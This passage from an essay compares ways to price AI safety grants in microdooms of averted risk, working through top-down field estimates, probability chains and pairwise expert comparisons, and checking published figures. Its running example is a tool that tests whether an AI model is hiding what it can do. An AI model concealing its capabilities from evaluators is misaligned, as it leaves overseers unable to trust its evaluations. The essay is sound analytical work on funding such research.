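Next, they ask how much of that danger would disappear if the field did twice as much work. Their average answer is 3%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. They expect the field to have 500 researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, so the 500 extra people needed to double it would each avert an average of 0.006% of the danger. With logarithmic returns, the first of them would avert about 1.4 times that average, the same factor of 1/ln 2 as before.

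Third, recruiting a researcher today may bring others into the field. The authors assume that one recruit eventually becomes 2.3 researchers. Multiplying all the factors so far gives nearly 11 microdooms per recruit.

The fourth step is the cost of a whole career, $6 million. On these averages, a microdoom costs about $550,000. Five hundred careers cost $3 billion, which matches the total spending at which the two causes are compared.

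Their full simulation gives a range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ of humanity's long-term potential per dollar. If an AI catastrophe destroys nearly all of that potential, as they assume, this is $100,000 to $50 million per microdoom, with a geometric midpoint of about $2.2 million. The $300,000 grant is worth 0.13 microdooms at the midpoint and about 0.5 when calculated by multiplying the averages. The two results differ, as Sempere's median and mean do, because a small chance that the work is extremely effective pulls the average up.

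The multiplier of 2.3 is generous because, as the authors acknowledge, it counts the benefit of more than one person's work but only one salary. The $3 billion figure biases the estimate the other way. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If the world ends up spending $30 billion on AI safety, the last dollar removes a tenth as much risk as it does at $3 billion.

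The same property strongly affects the paper's comparison. In the version that used a survey of researchers, the next dollar for resilient foods was 400 times as cost-effective as one for AI safety, but the hundred-millionth was only 6 times as cost-effective. Less than $1 million had gone directly into resilient foods, so their next dollar was near the steep start of its curve, while the next AI safety dollar was far along its own. The paper reports 98% to 99% confidence that resilient foods win at the current margin, and 84% to 93% confidence for the hundred-millionth dollar. It cautions that these figures leave out doubts about the models themselves.

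The AI half deserves scrutiny because three of the four authors are associated with ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods and could gain from the conclusion. A model that underrated AI safety work would have helped their case, but not all their changes to the inherited model had that effect. They raised both the estimates of AI risk, which favours AI safety, and the cost of a researcher, which counts against it. A more serious problem is that they didn't test how sensitive the AI half was to its inputs, on the grounds that the earlier project had already considered its uncertainties.

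The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three assessments of the paper. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40 out of 100 and objected that a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a bad enough model of AI safety. Bates wanted a comparison with doing nothing, and was surprised that the authors hadn't tried any alternative to logarithmic returns when so much depended on that assumption. Anca Hanea, an expert on risk analysis, gave it 80 but noted that nobody had tested the structure of the models. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65 and thought the authors had disclosed their interests adequately. David Reinstein's *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (2023) quotes Bates as calling it premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods "on the basis of this paper alone". The authors replied that they had wanted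 to attract money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

A companion paper, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues' *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, compares AI safety with preparing for a collapse of the electricity supply. It reaches a similar conclusion, with about 99% confidence at the current margin, but it uses a slightly modified version of the same AI model, so it adds no independent evidence about what a dollar spent on AI safety buys.

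A more recent price comes from a website launched in 2026 that ranks wealthy donors by the expected number of lives their gifts save. Its default for AI safety is about $1.2 million per microdoom, which makes the running grant worth 0.25 microdooms. The site also quotes $137 per life over a hundred-year horizon. The two prices are consistent, since together they imply about 8,800 lives per microdoom, close to a millionth of the world's population. The AI safety price is also within a factor of two of the resilient-foods paper's midpoint, but this only weakly confirms either figure because language models did most of the site's research, largely by combining existing estimates.

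In the running example, the $300,000 grant pays for two researcher-years and some training, and the trainee then works for four more years on somebody else's money. The calculations per researcher-year credit those four years to the grant, but the calculations per dollar do not. If those years cost $150,000 each, the total cost is $900,000, and counting all of it triples the estimates from Sempere and the donor ranking. Tripling the estimate from Denkenberger and colleagues would count the trainee twice, because their multiplier already includes people who join later.

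| Model | Kind of share | Running example, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 post, Pareto mean | average | 343 |
| 2023 post, logarithmic, 350 workers | marginal | 60 |
| 2023 post, logarithmic, 1,100 workers | marginal | 19 |
| 2023 post, linear | marginal | 12 |
| Hazem, 25% baseline | marginal | 4.8 |
| Sempere, mean | average | 4.1 |
| Sempere, median | average | 1.1 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, averages multiplied | marginal | 0.5 |
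| 2026 donor ranking | not distinguished | 0.25 |
| Hazem, mistaken 0.75% baseline | marginal | 0.14 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, midpoint | marginal | 0.13 |

The top row is an average presented as the value of a career, the second uses an old headcount, and the second-lowest contains a known error. Without these three rows, the answers range from 0.13 to 19, a factor of about 150.

### Whether the total is easier to guess

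People use top-down models because they find the field's total effect easier to think about than one project's, which is the reason Sempere gives. Modelling a single researcher means multiplying the chance that their research agenda is sound by the chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The result is so small that Sempere has no intuition about it, whereas the impact of a whole community is large enough to grasp.

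The whole field's effect is in some ways easier to estimate than a single project's. Few people can intuitively distinguish one in a million from one in ten million, but most can say whether they believe AI safety research has cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The total is also limited, because the field can't remove more risk than there is. An evaluator who assesses a thousand projects separately has no such limit and could slightly overestimate each one.

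Although people can picture the whole field's effect, their guesses at it differ by a factor of a thousand. The 2023 post put it at 10 percentage points. Sempere considered 5 points definitely too high, chose 2 as a reasonable upper bound, and went down to 0.01. Dividing all these guesses by 1,100 workers doesn't bring them proportionally closer. Hazem thought the field's effect could be 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on the assumed return per doubling.

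The field's total effect is hard to estimate because it requires imagining a world in which the field never existed. AI companies want models that follow instructions, so they might have developed some of the same techniques for commercial reasons. Some of the people now in AI safety might have worked on making AI more capable instead. A single project's effect is smaller and harder to put into numbers, but it is much easier to imagine what would have happened without the project. Removing one paper changes very little else, and a specialist can often name the group that would have published something similar a year later.

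Asking about a future doubling avoids some of this, because the evaluator only has to compare the current field with a larger one. It also gives a marginal effect directly. The return per doubling, stated as a percentage of the evaluator's own baseline, therefore looks like the best input for a top-down estimate. The resulting range is still wide. With a 10% baseline and 15,000 quality-adjusted years of research, the returns of 0.1% to 10% per doubling that Denkenberger and colleagues considered make the running grant worth between 0.04 and 3.8 microdooms.

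The guess about the field's total effect should cover the same people as the headcount. Sempere's upper limit of 10,000 people includes researchers whose work is relevant to AI safety even if they don't call it that. But someone asked what "the AI safety community" has achieved will probably think of a few well-known organisations, and dividing those organisations' effect among 10,000 people underestimates each researcher's effect.

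Even a perfect estimate of the field's total effect would not help a funder choose between two proposals of the same size. The method gives both the same score because it counts only years of work or dollars. An evaluator who wants to favour the better proposal has to add a weight for quality, and judging by the Pareto model, this weight could easily matter more than anything else in the calculation.

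### A total that may be negative

In all these models, the field reduces risk, but some people who worry a great deal about AI are not sure that it has. Sempere points out that people from the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. People who warn that AI will be powerful also alert ambitious people to that power.

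In the discussion of Hazem's calculator, Michael Dickens called the possibility of net harm the model's biggest omission. He believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and that work on current models may crowd out more important long-term research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, went further, arguing that all of the difficulty is in making the effect positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm by taking up attention, and exaggerated claims of progress encourage false hope.

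Sempere modelled only the positive effects, reasoning that technical safety research is relatively harmless. Denkenberger and colleagues also left out negative effects, arguing that both causes could backfire and that neither seemed more likely to. That may be acceptable for ranking the two causes, but as Bates noted, it could hide the fact that neither deserves money. The omission is harder to defend when estimating an absolute figure in microdooms.

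Hazem suggested correcting for possible harm by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% per doubling instead of 10%. With a 30% chance of harm it would be 4%, and with a 50% chance it would be zero. If harms and benefits are about the same size, doubts about whether growth helps or harms change the answer much less than doubts about the return per doubling, but they become the more important of the two as the chance of harm approaches 50%.

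Dickens was not convinced that adjusting the model was the right response. He thought nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan for avoiding more of it. A funder could ask an applicant for the same two things, and would learn more about that particular grant from the answer than from a probability of harm for the entire field.

The history of the field may also be a poor guide to the next grant. Sempere notes that the field may no longer be able to draw much more attention to AI, because everyone already knows about it. Suppose AI safety research has removed 2 percentage points of risk and the attention it attracted has added 1.9. A top-down model would divide the net reduction of 0.1 points among the workers. A new evaluation tool that attracts no further attention would share in the benefits without the harms, so it would be worth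 20 times what the model assigns it. A project that mainly helps a company sell its models faster could increase risk even if the field as a whole has greatly reduced it.

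## Multiply the steps from an output to an averted catastrophe

A pathway estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps by which a particular paper or tool would prevent a catastrophe. Unlike a top-down estimate, it can therefore give different scores to two proposals with the same budget.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, the rule is

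**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)**

### Chains for the running example

Research lowers the risk only if it changes what somebody does. A chain of steps must therefore include an action by someone with some power over a dangerous system, such as an engineer at the company that built it or an official who can block its release.

Suppose the tool in the running example tests whether an AI model is hiding what it can do. The 10% in this chain is the baseline risk from earlier sections, and the other probabilities are illustrative guesses.

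| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Without the grant, AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
| The developer of the system responsible runs the tool on it in time | 2% |
| The tool reveals a danger that no other test would have revealed | 5% |
| The developer changes its plans because of the result | 40% |
| The change prevents the catastrophe, and doesn't just delay it or leave it to another developer | 10% |
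| **Product** | **0.000004, or 4 microdooms** |

If each of the four guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could be anywhere from 0.25 to 64 microdooms. The extremes are unlikely because they require all four guesses to be off by the full factor in the same direction. If the 90% range for each guess runs from half to double its value, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the product is about 1 to 16 microdooms.

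A funder can also use a chain to see where more effort would help. If a leading developer committed to running the tool on every new model, the 2% might become 20%, and the tool would be worth 40 microdooms. Evidence that people have used similar tools would help set that percentage.

The calculation for the paper starts from the same 10% and multiplies it by three probabilities: that the engineers building the dangerous system use the paper's method (0.5%), that the method removes the flaw that would have caused the catastrophe (2%), and that nobody else has found an equally good fix in time (10%). The product is 1 microdoom. The last probability is necessary even though the example sets the share due to the grant to 1, because that share covers only whether this paper would have existed without the money. Another group could still publish a substitute.

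One of the two ways a trainee can help avert a catastrophe is by influencing an important decision. The trainee has to work for the developer of the dangerous system or a government body that oversees it (5%), take part in a decision on which the catastrophe depends (1%), give different advice from whoever would otherwise have had the job (10%), and have that advice followed and work (20%). Multiplying these probabilities by the 10% baseline gives another 1 microdoom.

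The trainee will also do research. On these guesses, the two paid researchers produce 5 microdooms in two researcher-years, or 2.5 per researcher-year. The trainee's four years count as two under the beginner's weights in Hazem's calculator, so they add 5 microdooms. The whole grant is worth 4 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 11 microdooms. This is within the range of the top-down estimates, 0.13 to 19, but that is weak evidence for the result because anyone who knows the range can choose probabilities that give an answer inside it.

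### Checking the GovAI estimate

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) includes a short chain of steps for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The post is mainly about a different method, and Sempere offered the chain as an example with "very quick numbers". The chain follows GovAI's own account of how its work could matter. One version uses a single guess for each input, and the other uses a range.

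| Step | Single guess | 90% range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| They build it in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| The builder is DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI's work raises the chance that it goes well | 50% to 55%, or 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| **Product, in basis points** | **16.2** | | **5.2** |

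Sempere reports 8.1 basis points for the single guesses and 52 for the ranges. Neither figure follows from its inputs.

The 8.1 is exactly half of 16.2, most likely because the calculation treated the 5% as a relative improvement. Five per cent of 50% is 2.5 percentage points, and 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.025 gives 8.1 basis points. But the post describes a rise from 50% to 55%, which is 5 percentage points.

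The figure of 52 basis points looks like it is off by one decimal place. In the software Sempere used, "0.01 to 0.3" means a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, with 90% of its probability between those two values. Running the published code gives a mean of about 0.052%, or 5.2 basis points, not the 0.52% in the post. The median is 1.1 basis points, and the 90% range is about 0.06 to 21 basis points.

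A reader could have caught this error without running the code. The code draws the inputs independently, so the mean of the product is close to the product of the means. All four means are lower than the corresponding single guesses, so the second answer has to be lower than the first. Sempere reported that it was about six times higher and wrote that a difference of around an order of magnitude was no great surprise. That would be reasonable if the estimates came from two evaluators with different opinions, but here one person put similar numbers through the same formula.

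A few lines later, the post uses a third figure, a reduction of 0.72%, to value GovAI's work. At the same $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, that work would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. With the corrected 5.2 basis points, it would be worth about $0.5 billion to $5 billion. This is still far above the institute's budget, so Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity holds.

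The result depends much more on the last input. Sempere based the 5 points mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become Head of Long-term Strategy and Governance at DeepMind, and called this way of estimating "very crude". The appointment is good evidence that somebody with GovAI's concerns could speak to the people in charge, but little evidence that those people would act differently as a result or that the difference would prevent a catastrophe, which are separate steps in the tool's chain.

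The chain also measures the value of the whole institute. To value Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of $429,770, an evaluator would still have to estimate how much of GovAI's later influence depended on it.

These problems are easy to find because Sempere published every input, and Sempere considers this openness the method's main advantage. Sempere also warns that writing out a clear pathway might take too long for a small grant, and suggests templates that evaluators could reuse. The later essay on funding thresholds rates direct estimates of risk reduction as feasible "with effort" but only "maybe" recommends them, because an evaluator who takes the estimate far enough may stop trusting the result.

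### Rethink Priorities' model of AI projects

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built something close to such a template. Its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, released in 2023, lets users compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For AI, it compresses the chain into a few settings: the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of a success (G) and the size of a backfire (B). The expected reduction in risk is

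**P(effect) × [P(good) × G − P(bad) × B]**

By default, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, the effect has a 70% chance of being good. A success lowers the risk by between 1 and 55 microdooms, and a backfire raises it by 30% as much. For a success of 20 microdooms, the expected reduction is 0.036 × (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 6), or 0.44 microdooms. If the running example's grant were a project of this kind, its expected reduction would be between 0.02 and 1.2 microdooms.

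The model also includes an AI "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion, and its default chance of having no effect is even higher, at 97.3%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2023) found this strange, since a project that size should be more likely to either succeed or backfire, and the staff member who replied agreed.

Another reply defended the low odds of success on the grounds that the technical problem may be so hard that no amount of money solves it, or so easy that somebody would have solved it anyway. Even if the difficulty is in between, developers and governments still have to adopt the solution. This is a sensible argument for low odds, but not for 2.7% in particular. The staff had hoped to provide authoritative defaults, but they couldn't agree on them and told users to put "very little trust" in the ones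 they published.

People have quoted results from the model anyway. Sempere repeats a figure of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, and says it comes from default settings under which $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 83 times the quoted figure.

The 0.6% is doubtful. It comes from a rough calculation in the forum discussion by a commenter who thought the defaults were too pessimistic and used a 3% chance of success. Another commenter pointed out that 2.7% was the chance of any effect, that the chance of a good effect was only 1.9%, and that the calculation left out backfires. With both corrections, the reduction is about 0.33% and a basis point costs $240 million to $610 million. The 0.6% may also be a relative reduction rather than an absolute one,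 since Rethink Priorities measures a project's effect as a proportional cut in yearly risk. In that case, it is only 6 basis points at a 10% baseline, and each basis point costs $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion even before the corrections.

The software simulates 150,000 possible futures instead of multiplying averages, and in each one it picks at random whether the project succeeds, backfires or does nothing. When users include the distant future, the average result can be positive in one run and negative in the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of simulations. This is probably because, as a commenter pointed out, a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction does so in an average of only 1.5 of the 150,000 futures, and in about 22% of runs it never does. The commenter suggested calculating the change in the probability of extinction exactly and simulating only the value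 of survival. An evaluator who wants an answer in microdooms needs only the exact calculation, which can be done in a spreadsheet.

Rethink Priorities has since built a model for its Cross-Cause Fund. The model rates whole funds by the cost-effectiveness of the next dollar they would spend, so it is even further from scoring a single paper.

### Too many steps and missing steps

Long chains tend to give answers that are too low. An evaluator who gives each of eight steps a 60% chance gets 1.7%, a tenth of the 17% they would get with 80% chances, yet few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance. People also forget to raise the later probabilities once earlier steps have succeeded. A developer that has already run an unfamiliar test on its most valuable model probably takes such tests seriously, so it should be more likely than a typical company to act on the result.

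Critics call this tendency the multiple-stage fallacy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the case for an AI catastrophe before 2070 into several claims in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Responding to comments on the report, he accepted that the fallacy was a concern, but argued that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. The bias can enter a grant's score twice if the baseline risk was also calculated by multiplying a long chain of probabilities.

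The best protection is to use few steps, merge those that usually happen together, and check whether the product is believable. The last four steps of the tool's chain multiply to 0.00004, so if returns didn't diminish, 25,000 equally good tools would remove the whole danger. Someone who finds 25,000 absurdly high or low should change at least one of the steps.

Leaving out a step makes the answer too high. The last step in the tool's chain accounts for the chance that another developer would cause the same catastrophe anyway. Without it, the answer would rise from 4 microdooms to 40. A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong probability because there is no number to check.

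*Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (Taylor, 2022) originally calculated a researcher's average effect rather than the marginal effect. After a commenter noticed this, Taylor added a correction based on how much the community would achieve at half its size, assuming that each new researcher contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before. If half the community would achieve 80% as much as the whole, the next researcher adds only about 18% of the average.

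### Correlated steps and multiple routes

Multiplying overall averages gives the wrong answer when two steps have a common cause. Suppose that companies will turn out to be either careful or reckless, with equal probability. If they are careful, there is a 50% chance that they use a safety tool and a 2% chance of catastrophe. If they are reckless, the chances are 5% and 18%. The average chance that they use the tool is 27.5% and the average risk is 10%, which multiply to 2.75%. But the probability that companies use the tool and a catastrophe threatens is only 0.95%, because companies are less likely to use the tool when the risk is high.

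The running example avoids this error if the evaluator reads the table's heading literally. The 2% is then the chance that the developer uses the tool given that AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe. That is probably lower than the chance that a typical developer uses it. In the example with careful and reckless companies, the right figure for this step would be 9.5%, not 27.5%.

Rethink Priorities draws all its inputs independently and warns that an overlooked correlation could reverse a comparison between projects. For example, if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative. That correlation affects the value of survival but not the number of microdooms, which depends directly on any correlations between uptake, competence and danger.

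Evaluators can also underestimate an output by following only one route. A regulator might use the tool even if no developer did, or another research group might build a better test from its code. If two independent routes would avert a catastrophe with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is almost exactly a + b when both are tiny, so an evaluator can add the microdooms from each route.

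The routes that an evaluator leaves out can matter a lot. In the single-guess version of the GovAI chain, DeepMind has only a 3.24% chance of building AGI in Britain before 2030. If GovAI's work raised the chance of a good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point in all other futures, that would add 9.7 basis points to the original 16.2.

### Outputs that do harm

Some outputs make AI easier to sell and so speed up its development. Dickens attributed this harm to much past safety research. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out that alignment work has commercial value as well as safety value, and describe four problems that could make it increase large-scale risks. They recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

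Every input in the GovAI chain is positive, so the answer can't be negative. Rethink Priorities' model allows for harm, but with the default settings, backfires reduce the expected benefit by only 13%. A project would do more harm than good on average only if a backfire were more than 2.3 times as large as a success.

This may be too reassuring, because the model makes harm proportional to benefit, and there is no obvious reason it should be. In the discussion of the model, a commenter suggested separate settings for harmful effects. The staff member who replied agreed that these would be more realistic, but said that adding settings had drawbacks too. The model also treats each effect as either good or bad, but a tool might reveal a dangerous flaw in one system and also help the same company release its next system sooner.

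A chain for the harm, subtracted from the benefits, handles both problems. For faster AI development, the calculation is

**risk added = time by which dangerous AI arrives earlier × risk added per unit of time lost**

Suppose that losing a year of preparation would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. Bringing dangerous AI forward by three and a half hours would then cancel the 4 microdooms the tool averts, and bringing it forward by just under ten hours would cancel the whole grant's 11.

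Nobody can observe a change of a few hours in the arrival of AGI, but an evaluator can convert it into work saved. If a year of progress takes 50,000 full-time engineers, and progress is proportional to their work, three and a half hours of progress takes about 20 engineer-years. A general testing tool that every AI company used daily could plausibly save that much work. A specialised test for hidden abilities probably wouldn't, unless companies also used it to find abilities they could sell.

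If ten times as many developers use the tool, its harm and benefit may both be ten times as large, so a funder who promotes a tool with a negative net effect makes things worse. The net effect depends on what developers use the tool for, which an evaluator can sometimes learn by asking them.

Sempere suggests that funders could support only research that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but adds that even this work could draw ambitious people's attention to AI. Funders could instead accept some chance of harm and include it in the expected value. An evaluator who thinks a grant has a 60% chance of averting 10 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 10 should report both the expected reduction of 2 microdooms and the 40% chance of harm, because a harmless grant could have the same expected reduction.

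## Compare outputs with one another and tie them to one anchor

A specialist may be fairly sure that a paper is worth less than a tool built by the same team, even with no idea whether the paper averts one microdoom or a hundred. The relative value method uses such comparisons to build a scale, so only one item, the anchor, needs an absolute guess.

### Fitting the scale

People's answers usually conflict. Suppose an evaluator makes three comparisons within the running example:

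| Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|
| Tool against paper | 4 times as valuable |
| Trainee against tool | 10 times as valuable |
| Trainee against paper | 5 times as valuable |

Going by way of the tool, the trainee is worth 4 × 10 = 40 papers, but the direct answer is 5.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, resolved such conflicts by taking the geometric mean of the estimates from different chains of comparisons. He used every chain from an item to a reference item that only rises or only falls in value, and multiplied the ratios along each one. If three chains make B worth 60, 20 and 25 times as much as A, the estimate is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. In the running example, the trainee is worth √(40 × 5), or about 14 papers. The tool stays at 4 because its only other route to the paper goes up to the trainee and down again.

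This method counts a chain of several guesses as heavily as one direct guess, although the chain has more room for error. The statistician Jonas Moss proposed linear regression instead. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, assumes that each stated ratio is the ratio of two underlying values multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms gives

**Y_ij = β_i − β_j + σε_ij**

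Here Y_ij is the logarithm of the stated ratio between items i and j, β_i and β_j are the logarithms of their values, ε_ij is random noise and σ is the typical size of the person's errors. The regression finds the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the paper's value is 1, so that its logarithm is 0, and t and r are the logarithms for the tool and the trainee, the sum is

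**(t − ln 4)² + (r − t − ln 10)² + (r − ln 5)²**

The sum of squared errors is smallest at t = ln 2 and r = ln 10. The paper is therefore worth 1, the tool 2 and the trainee 10, and each of the three answers was off by a factor of two. In the trainee's value, the direct answer of 5 papers gets twice the weight of the 40 papers from the chain.

The evaluator has to fix one value because adding the same number to every β leaves all the differences unchanged. The comparisons must also link all the items. If people compare papers only with papers and trainees only with trainees, a funder cannot calculate how many papers a trainee is worth.

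### Fifteen research works

In March 2022, Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 documents, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one or two hours using an app that showed two documents at a time, and entered the ratio of their values. The app's sorting procedure prevented anyone from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, but the ratios could still conflict.

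The researchers ranked the documents in a fairly similar order but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, which makes the best document about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain were 2, 100 and 2, which multiply to a ratio of 400, but the direct answer for the same two documents was 33. In Leech's answers, one pair differed by a factor of 10 through one route and 50,000 through another.

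Part of the spread came from the fitting method. When Moss ran the regression on Leech's answers, the values covered only about nine orders of magnitude, so the ratio of best to worst was several thousand times smaller than in Sempere's calculation. This is probably because long chains tend to exaggerate differences, as Yagudin's did, and the geometric mean gives those chains full weight.

In the comments, Leech defended gaps even larger than nine orders of magnitude. He compared *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on advanced AI, with a stub in an online wiki about a voting-reform charity. The stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Another commenter pointed to an essay arguing that charities within a field probably differ by less than a factor of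 five. The two positions can be reconciled, because a funder choosing between grants has already excluded outputs like the wiki stub.

Moss used σ to score each person's inconsistency. Five of the six scored between 0.86 and 1.04, so their typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about 9, even though Sempere had described him as generally consistent and unusually careful about it. Without four of his 36 answers, his score was 0.87. Dropping the worst answers would lower anyone's score, but this result suggests that a few extreme ratios caused most of his inconsistency.

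Moss advises people not to aim for consistency. An answer calculated from earlier ones adds no new information. It is better to answer each question afresh, even repeating some, and let the regression average out the errors.

Moss also measured how well the six researchers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.70, with pairs ranging from 0.40 to 0.91. Moss was impressed, but a funder should be less impressed, because the measure compares disagreements with the overall spread of values, which was enormous on a list that included both a forum comment and Shannon's paper. If the values have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a score of 0.70 is compatible with two people typically differing by a factor of about 15 on a single document. On a shortlist of ten decent grant applications, the same disagreements would produce a much lower score.

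Linch Zhang, one of the six, doubted that anyone has much intuition for this quantity. Most of the impact of research depends on whether some specific thing happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report. Zhang thought that a researcher who hasn't looked into that has little basis for an estimate. Some participants were also unsure whether "value" meant everything that followed from a work or only what would not have happened without it.

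### Nine grants

Sempere tried again in September 2022 with real grants and clearer instructions. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, six people with some knowledge of AI safety compared nine grants, including the one to GovAI. They estimated in hindsight how much difference each grant had made, giving ranges instead of single numbers.

Most of them did this both with the app and with a tree in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

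Five people each gave two 90% intervals for each of nine grants, one from each method, making 45 pairs. In 19 pairs (42%), the two intervals did not overlap, so they can't both contain the true value. If the intervals were accurate, each would miss the true value 10% of the time, so at least one in a pair would miss at most 20% of the time. Either these people were much too confident, or the two methods led them to estimate different things.

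Participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and gave a best guess. About a month later, five of the six held an hour-long discussion, the sixth read the notes, and all six estimated again. This time, their intervals mostly overlapped. On a scale where the nine grants add up to roughly 100, their final ranges for the GovAI grant were 0.1 to 1,000, −16 to 54, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124, and 48 to 90.

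All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but overlap is a low standard of agreement. A range of 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything, and the participant whose range ended at 54 thought the grant might have done harm. The change in the central estimates is also hard to interpret, because participants gave means before the discussion and medians after it. Means are more sensitive to extreme possibilities, so the medians can be closer together even if nobody has changed their mind.

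The geometric mean and the regression also cannot handle a harmful grant, because a negative number has no logarithm. Sempere writes that this "wrought havoc" when some estimates for a grant were positive and others negative. For the final round, participants instead divided about 100 units of value among the grants, which allows for negative amounts. Some found this less painful than comparing pairs.

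The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere calculated that, at that rate, the equivalent of between half and two full-time workers could cover every grant in effective altruism, assuming 300 to 1,000 grants a year. He recommended using relative values for minor decisions and pathway estimates for important ones.

### Agreement after discussion

Sempere considers the convergence a "weak and positive signal" of accuracy. One reason for optimism is a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions should not go on disagreeing. Discussion can also bring out facts that only one person knows. Leech had suggested a discussion after the first exercise for this reason, since a large disagreement about a book may come from different beliefs about how many of its buyers read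 it.

People also converge because they defer to whoever is most confident. This improves the estimates if that person knows the grant well, but otherwise it spreads a mistake. In the second exercise, everyone had also received a briefing with some of Sempere's opinions, though some participants said they paid little attention to them. As a check, Sempere suggested having a separate group estimate the same grants independently.

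A similar check now exists for research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers judge pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then kept only the judgements that researchers had marked as strongly confident. Together, discussion and filtering raised how often the resulting verdicts matched those of researchers whose scores had not gone into them, from 53% to 68%.

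The 53% is more worrying, since tossing a coin would give 50%. The rise to 68% is better evidence than overlapping intervals, but it's impossible to tell how much of it came from discussion, because keeping only confident judgements removes close calls and would raise agreement even without discussion. Agreeing with another researcher also doesn't show that the preferred proposal would do more good.

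Baig and colleagues built their data set to test whether AI models can judge research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the human verdicts 60% of the time on its 92 pairs, where estimated human agreement was 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The model did better with more time to reason, and some of its mistakes came from overrating proposals that closely answered the prompt they were written for.

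Models may still be better at comparing than at scoring. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, a project that uses The Unjournal's reviews, cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that having models compare AI conference papers in pairs worked significantly better than having them rate papers.

Pairwise judgements of which proposal is better produce a ranking but no ratios, so a funder couldn't use either result to convert anything into microdooms. But a funder could use many such cheap judgements to rank the proposals, then ask experts for a few ratios to estimate how much better one is than another.

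### Prices in trained researchers

In August 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. He had asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. He excluded 11 of the 61 people who answered, mostly for failing a comprehension question.

One of the goods was $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. At the median, respondents thought this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. The other medians imply these prices:

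| Good | Value in extra researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical AI policy worker | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| Extraordinary policy worker | 15 |
| One big AI company's safety orientation, improved by 5 points | 20 |
| US AI policy, improved by 5 points | 65 |

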